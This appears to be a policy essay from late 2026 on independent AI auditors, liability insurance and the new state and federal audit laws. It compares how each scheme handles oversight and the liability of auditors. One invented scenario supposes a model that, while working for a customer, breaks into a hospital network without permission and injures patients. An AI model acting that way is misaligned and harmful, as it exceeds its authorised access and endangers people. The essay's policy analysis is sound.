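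A clean record would not help the overseer much. If one certifier's clients had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's had a 0.1 per cent chance, the first group would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, and the second group a 99.5 per cent chance. The overseer would probably see two perfect records, although the first group was ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year.

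Private bodies could also still make decisions about public values after the reform. A government that asks for "reasonably low" accident rates leaves someone else to decide what is reasonable. Hadfield and Clark reply that each country can refuse to license methods it distrusts. In their example of face recognition, some private regulators check the data used to train a system, others test its results on different groups, and one asks a panel of people to judge whether it treats them fairly. A country might accept all of these methods or only some. The objection applies more strongly to Ball's version, because the private bodies write the standards and the commission is supposed to judge little beyond the bodies' technical ability.

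In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want lawmakers to specify which systems need independent checks, so that certifiers do not decide which risks deserve regulation. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the certifier examined. They argue that the leading developers now largely control what outsiders test, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. This should improve access, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that arrangements on the developers' terms could lead to capture.

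### Would compulsory insurance work better?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay the Institute for Law and AI also published in 2026, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then stand to lose their own capital if they underestimated the risk of harm.

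An insurer has better incentives than a certifier. A lenient certifier loses money only if an overseer notices and acts, whereas an insurer that charges a dangerous developer too little loses money when victims win their claims, even if no official understands what went wrong. Developers would still choose their insurer and might prefer the least demanding one, but an insurer that ignored risks to win business would later have to pay the resulting claims. The policy would also provide money for victims, which a certificate does not.

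Insurers might encourage precautions that individual developers would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all the houses. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that benefited them all. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had already argued that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets developers look for the cheapest effective precautions.

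The argument is much weaker for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public an average of $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000. If it cost $5 million, it would be well worth it for society, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it. The developer's own assets would cover some of the remaining loss, but bankruptcy would limit how much it paid.

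Other sources of capital could raise the limit. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, perhaps as a condition of their licence. Investors would receive regular payments but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making leading developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to form a mutual insurer and monitor each other. American nuclear operators already share some of the cost of an accident at any one plant. AI developers might also use such an arrangement to keep out competitors. Neither plan would provide unlimited money, so the public would still bear the worst losses.

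Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission from American regulators to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. When insurers stopped covering New Zealand's building certifiers, even firms with clean records had to close. A similar withdrawal from AI would force a government to either stop developers or suspend the insurance requirement. Stopping developers might be right if insurers withdrew because they had found an unacceptable danger, but they might withdraw only because they lacked the information to set a price.

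*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the second explanation. It reports that insurers often cannot see which models a client uses or whether the client's stated safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not reliably verify clients' security and so improve it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot assess catastrophic AI risks without trusted outside verification, and Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers need clear liability rules first.

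Insurance may therefore depend on the certifiers it was meant to replace. The most promising combination would let the insurer, rather than the developer, choose the certifier, because the insurer loses money if the certifier misses something. A public overseer would still need to look for dangers too large for any policy to cover. Ball's safe harbour would undermine this arrangement, because an insurer has little reason to investigate the misuse of a model if the victims cannot sue the developer.

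## The AI auditor laws of 2026: who answers if a certified system causes harm

Four American states passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026, but none adopted the full regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but does not license the auditors. California will approve and register auditors, though no developer has to use one. Connecticut will test a voluntary scheme with up to five approved verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study. None of these schemes is running yet. Connecticut's begins in October 2027, the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, and California's register is due by January 2029.

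### How California's bill lost its legal protection

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that state senator Jerry McNerney's bill changed a great deal between 2025 and its signing. In 2025 it would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Each body would have had to plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own, and to decertify models that fell short. In return, if someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or damaged property, the developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in the Ohio bill.

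Legislators later removed both the attorney general's role and the presumption. They gave the work to a new commission, then replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. In August 2026 some commentators called the bill dead. But on 30 August the state senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text.

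Under the act, an independent verification organization (IVO) is an auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must decide by 1 January 2028 what applicants have to show and how it will suspend or end a designation. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the act expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO before developing or using AI in California.

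An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This prevents a developer from paying only for a pass, but it does not stop one that dislikes a strict report from hiring a different IVO next time.

When deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider six things:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
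- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

A careless audit would fit the first or fifth item on the list. But the act gives the agency no power to fine an IVO, and the list does not include harm later caused by systems the IVO approved.

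The annual reports have a similar gap. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to its funding, governance or application. It does not have to disclose how many systems it assessed, how many fell short or what happened to them afterwards, so legislators may not be able to tell from the reports whether the assessments were any good.

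The act also affects lawsuits over harm from AI. If an audit followed a standard identified under the act, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This rule is much better for injured people than the 2025 presumption, which they would have had to overcome. But it gives developers little reason to volunteer, since a court might well have considered a careful audit relevant even without the act.

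### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably be covered, but a voluntary test of whether a model is dangerous might not be.

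To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its qualifications and a description of its methods. This does not show that the auditor is competent, and the agency publishes the information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence. They cannot audit their own work or a company in which they have a compromising interest, and their staff cannot seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from working for the client for a year afterwards. This ban would have been worth keeping, because one of the people who leaked lists of KPMG's upcoming inspections to the firm was an inspector who hoped for a job there.

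The audit report goes to the client, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must explain what the auditor could not examine, and the auditor must keep its evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate and obtain information. An auditor's own employees are the people most likely to know about a careless audit, so the act prohibits auditors from silencing or punishing employees who contact the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or who submit a report through the website.

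If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the finding. Accountancy firms that follow their own profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates violations by those firms and reports its findings to the agency. This avoids duplicating the accountants' rules but divides responsibility between two bodies. In the Wirecard case, two such bodies each waited for the other to act.

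### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had earlier passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

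The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act requires each company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are, broadly, the risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. From 2028, the company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

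The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must be competent, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But no public body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice.

Under this management-based rule, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it promised in its own framework. The act lists topics that the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and risks from the developer's internal use of its models, but does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could pass every audit with a framework that commits it to little.

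If the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. If the auditor finds serious departures from the rules, it recommends improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. However, breaking the framework is a violation, so the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

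The act contains no penalty for a careless auditor. The attorney general might still be able to penalise the developer, because the act requires an audit that follows generally accepted standards, and a careless audit arguably does not. This would give developers a reason to hire good auditors, but only if the state could detect bad audits.

That would be difficult. As DLA Piper points out, the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can restrict note-taking and copying or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. These restrictions make sense for security, since an auditor's notes could help someone steal a model. But without notes, an auditor may be unable to show later what it checked, as company auditors must when the PCAOB inspects their files.

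### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's rules are in section 47 of HB 5222, published as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). HB 5222 repeals and replaces an earlier pilot in SB 5, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates SB 5, the AI law, to 27 May.

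The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Each applicant must name the harms it intends to prevent, define an acceptable level of each risk and propose measurements and targets.

Under the act, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk for the department to approve. Verifiers therefore have a larger role than Fathom suggests when it says the state sets the safety goals. In this respect the act is closer to Ball's proposal than to Hadfield and Clark's. It does at least commit each verifier to targets that somebody can later compare with the results.

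The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if verification proves ineffective or misleading, if the verifier breaks the rules or is not independent, or if keeping it in the pilot would be against the public interest. It can also withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. This gives a verifier a direct reason to care about what happens after it issues a certificate, but California's list has no equivalent.

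A developer that volunteers for verification can use it as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, provided the harm falls within the approved scope. It cannot do so if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It also cannot use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. The act creates no presumption that a verified developer was careful.

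The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then it may know how many companies joined and whether the verifiers kept good records, but it is unlikely to know whether verification prevents rare disasters or how juries treat the evidence.

Virginia's law requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study IVOs, but does not authorise any auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition says legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

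### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed national licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) in June 2026. Their draft would have required large developers to undergo audits by licensed IVOs twice a year and would have given the IVOs a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would have had to disclose hazards the auditors found, with penalties of $1 million per violation.

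The part on advanced AI became the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Unlike the Illinois law, it would have auditors judge whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a developer could not pass just by following a weak one. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, explains that a licensed IVO would assess whether the framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

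Trahan later revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. It compares the bill with two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a separate set of principles from Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

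In early December 2026 none of these proposals was law. If Congress required equivalent audits, the Illinois act would let developers satisfy the state's rules by following federal rules that the state agency had formally recognised.

### The six questions

The table omits Virginia because the state has only ordered a study. The federal column combines the June draft with the July bill, and Congress may change any of it.

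| | California | Illinois | Connecticut | Federal drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | Agency designates IVOs; developer may hire one | Developer | Department approves up to five; developer may use one | Government licenses; developer hires |
| Who pays it? | Developer may pay, but not by result | Developer may pay, but not by result | No provision | Developer |
| Who can see its work? | Client; agency when investigating misconduct | Developer; state and public see a redacted report | Department receives data and a yearly report | Regulator learns of hazards found (June) |
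| Who can punish it? | Agency can end designation or registration | No provision | Department can suspend or revoke approval | Government can revoke licence |
| Who compensates the injured? | No provision on auditors | No new right to sue; existing remedies remain | No provision on verifiers | Auditors have a liability shield (June) |
| Who answers for the overseer? | Agency reports to legislature on its working groups | Agency reports yearly to legislature and governor | University institute reports to legislature by January 2029 | Regulator sits within the Commerce Department |

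### Sixty injured patients

In an invented case set in 2030, a large developer promises in its framework to test every month whether its model will break into computer systems without permission. The tests stop in March. In September an auditor accepts the developer's assurance that testing is up to date, without opening the records, and signs a clean report. Two months later the model, while working for a customer, breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts it down, and 60 patients are seriously injured. In this case, the state laws still apply as enacted, the developer has joined the voluntary schemes, and Congress has passed the federal scheme as drafted in the summer of 2026.

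In Illinois, the developer must report the incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The report need only give the date, a short description of the incident and why it qualifies. The act does not require the auditor to explain anything to the state or the patients.

California's agency can demand information from the auditor only if someone reports misconduct and the work was a covered audit. Connecticut's verifier already has to share data with the department, but the act sets no procedure for questioning the verifier after an accident. The June federal draft required the developer to report hazards its auditor found, which would not have helped here because the auditor found none.

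In Illinois, the developer is the easiest party to punish, because it stopped running the tests it had promised in its framework. It may also have made a false statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation. The auditor faces no penalty under the act and could audit the same developer the following year.

The other three schemes let the overseer remove the auditor from the market, but none expressly lets it fine the auditor. In the earlier example of a certifier with three clients, the detection rate needed to deter leniency would rise from 25 to 33 per cent without the fine. In Illinois, where the auditor has no licence to lose either, no detection rate would deter leniency unless the auditor also feared lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

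The patients would probably sue the developer first. In Connecticut, the developer could show the jury its verification even though the verifier had been careless. The patients could try to exclude the verification by proving that the developer misled the verifier about the tests. That would be harder if the developer had honestly believed its own assurance, and the patients would then have to persuade the jury that the verification was worth very little. In California, they could argue that the audit did not follow an approved standard and so does not count under the act.

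A claim against the auditor would be much less certain. None of the three state laws settles whether an auditor owes a duty of care to people harmed by a system it approved. Illinois creates no private right to sue over violations of its act but preserves rights under other laws. Under California's SB 813, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. A court in either state would have to apply ordinary negligence law, and courts disagreed on the similar question for ship surveyors and for TÜV Rheinland. If Congress kept the shield from the June draft, the claim could fail even where state courts would otherwise have allowed it.

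**Who pays?** If each patient's losses came to $2 million, the total would be $120 million. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue might be able to afford that, but a small audit firm almost certainly could not without insurance. None of the three state laws requires auditors to carry insurance. New Zealand required its building certifiers to carry it in 1991, and the EU's AI Act generally requires the private bodies that assess high-risk AI to do so.

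The lack of an insurance requirement would matter most if the developer went bankrupt, as the manufacturer of the PIP implants did. Patients who won against an uninsured auditor could then recover almost nothing. Penalties would not help them either, since Illinois puts the money into a fund controlled by the attorney general. Auditors might struggle to meet an insurance requirement at first, because insurers have little experience of AI audits.

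**Who answers for the agency?** In California, the agency must report to the legislature on what its working groups found while helping to develop the standards. Those groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The act does not require the agency to report on how well it supervised IVOs. The Illinois agency's yearly report covers incidents and recommended changes to the law, but need not cover audit quality.

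Connecticut does best on this question. The department has to evaluate its own pilot, but a university institute develops the criteria and methods and reports the results to legislators. That report is due nearly two years before the accident in this example, however, and the act doesn't require another. None of the state laws gives the patients a claim against the agency, and homeowners and air crash victims who tried to sue the overseers in earlier cases mostly lost.

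### The case for the laws and against them

Supporters argue that legislators cannot keep detailed safety tests up to date, while competing experts can. Fathom praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it left the methods to licensed organisations and let the government revoke a licence if an organisation's work failed in practice. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but called the July version the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in comments published by Capitol Releases.

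The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accountancy firms, which stake their reputations on each company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as proof that one case can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's collapse left so few large firms that prosecutors were reluctant to destroy another. A new AI auditing industry with only a handful of qualified auditors could have the same problem from the start.

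Technology companies lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not join them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Both have reasons besides safety to accept an audit of their own frameworks. They would choose the auditor, the penalties are small for companies of their size, and a clean report could reassure customers. Their position may still be sincere, but these reasons suggest that they might resist stronger rules, such as having the state choose the auditor.

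Opponents worry about cost, secrecy and uncertainty. The Washington Examiner reports industry complaints about the June federal draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. In Connecticut, the state's main business lobby, CBIA, objected to the pilot as proposed in SB 5. Its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* lists the pilot as a source of uncertainty for developers. That concern is hard to justify unless customers or insurers start to insist on verification, because the scheme is voluntary and its evidence can only help the developer.

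The opponents' best argument is that there is no agreed way to audit the safety of an advanced model. California's legislators effectively conceded this in AB 1405, which requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An early audit could therefore cost a lot and prove little. This is a good reason to start with narrow checks that two auditors could repeat, such as whether the developer carried out the tests it promised, but a weaker reason to have no audits, because opening the test records would have protected the patients in the example.

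### What OpenAI's staff could tell an evaluator

Outside auditors need to know which records to examine, and the people best able to tell them usually work for the developer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dispute with the company partly concerned contact with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

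OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

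The public accounts do not settle who was right or show that OpenAI withheld anything METR needed. A developer has to be able to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good motives. But in either version, the company decided what its staff could tell the evaluator and how, and it could dismiss those it thought had gone too far. Other employees who deal with evaluators will probably be more cautious, which could leave evaluators less informed even if every dismissal was justified.

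The new state laws only partly address this. Illinois entitles an auditor to the materials it reasonably needs, but an auditor cannot ask for a document it does not know exists. California's AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, but not those who work for the developer. The Illinois act protects a developer's safety staff if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they warn only the auditor.
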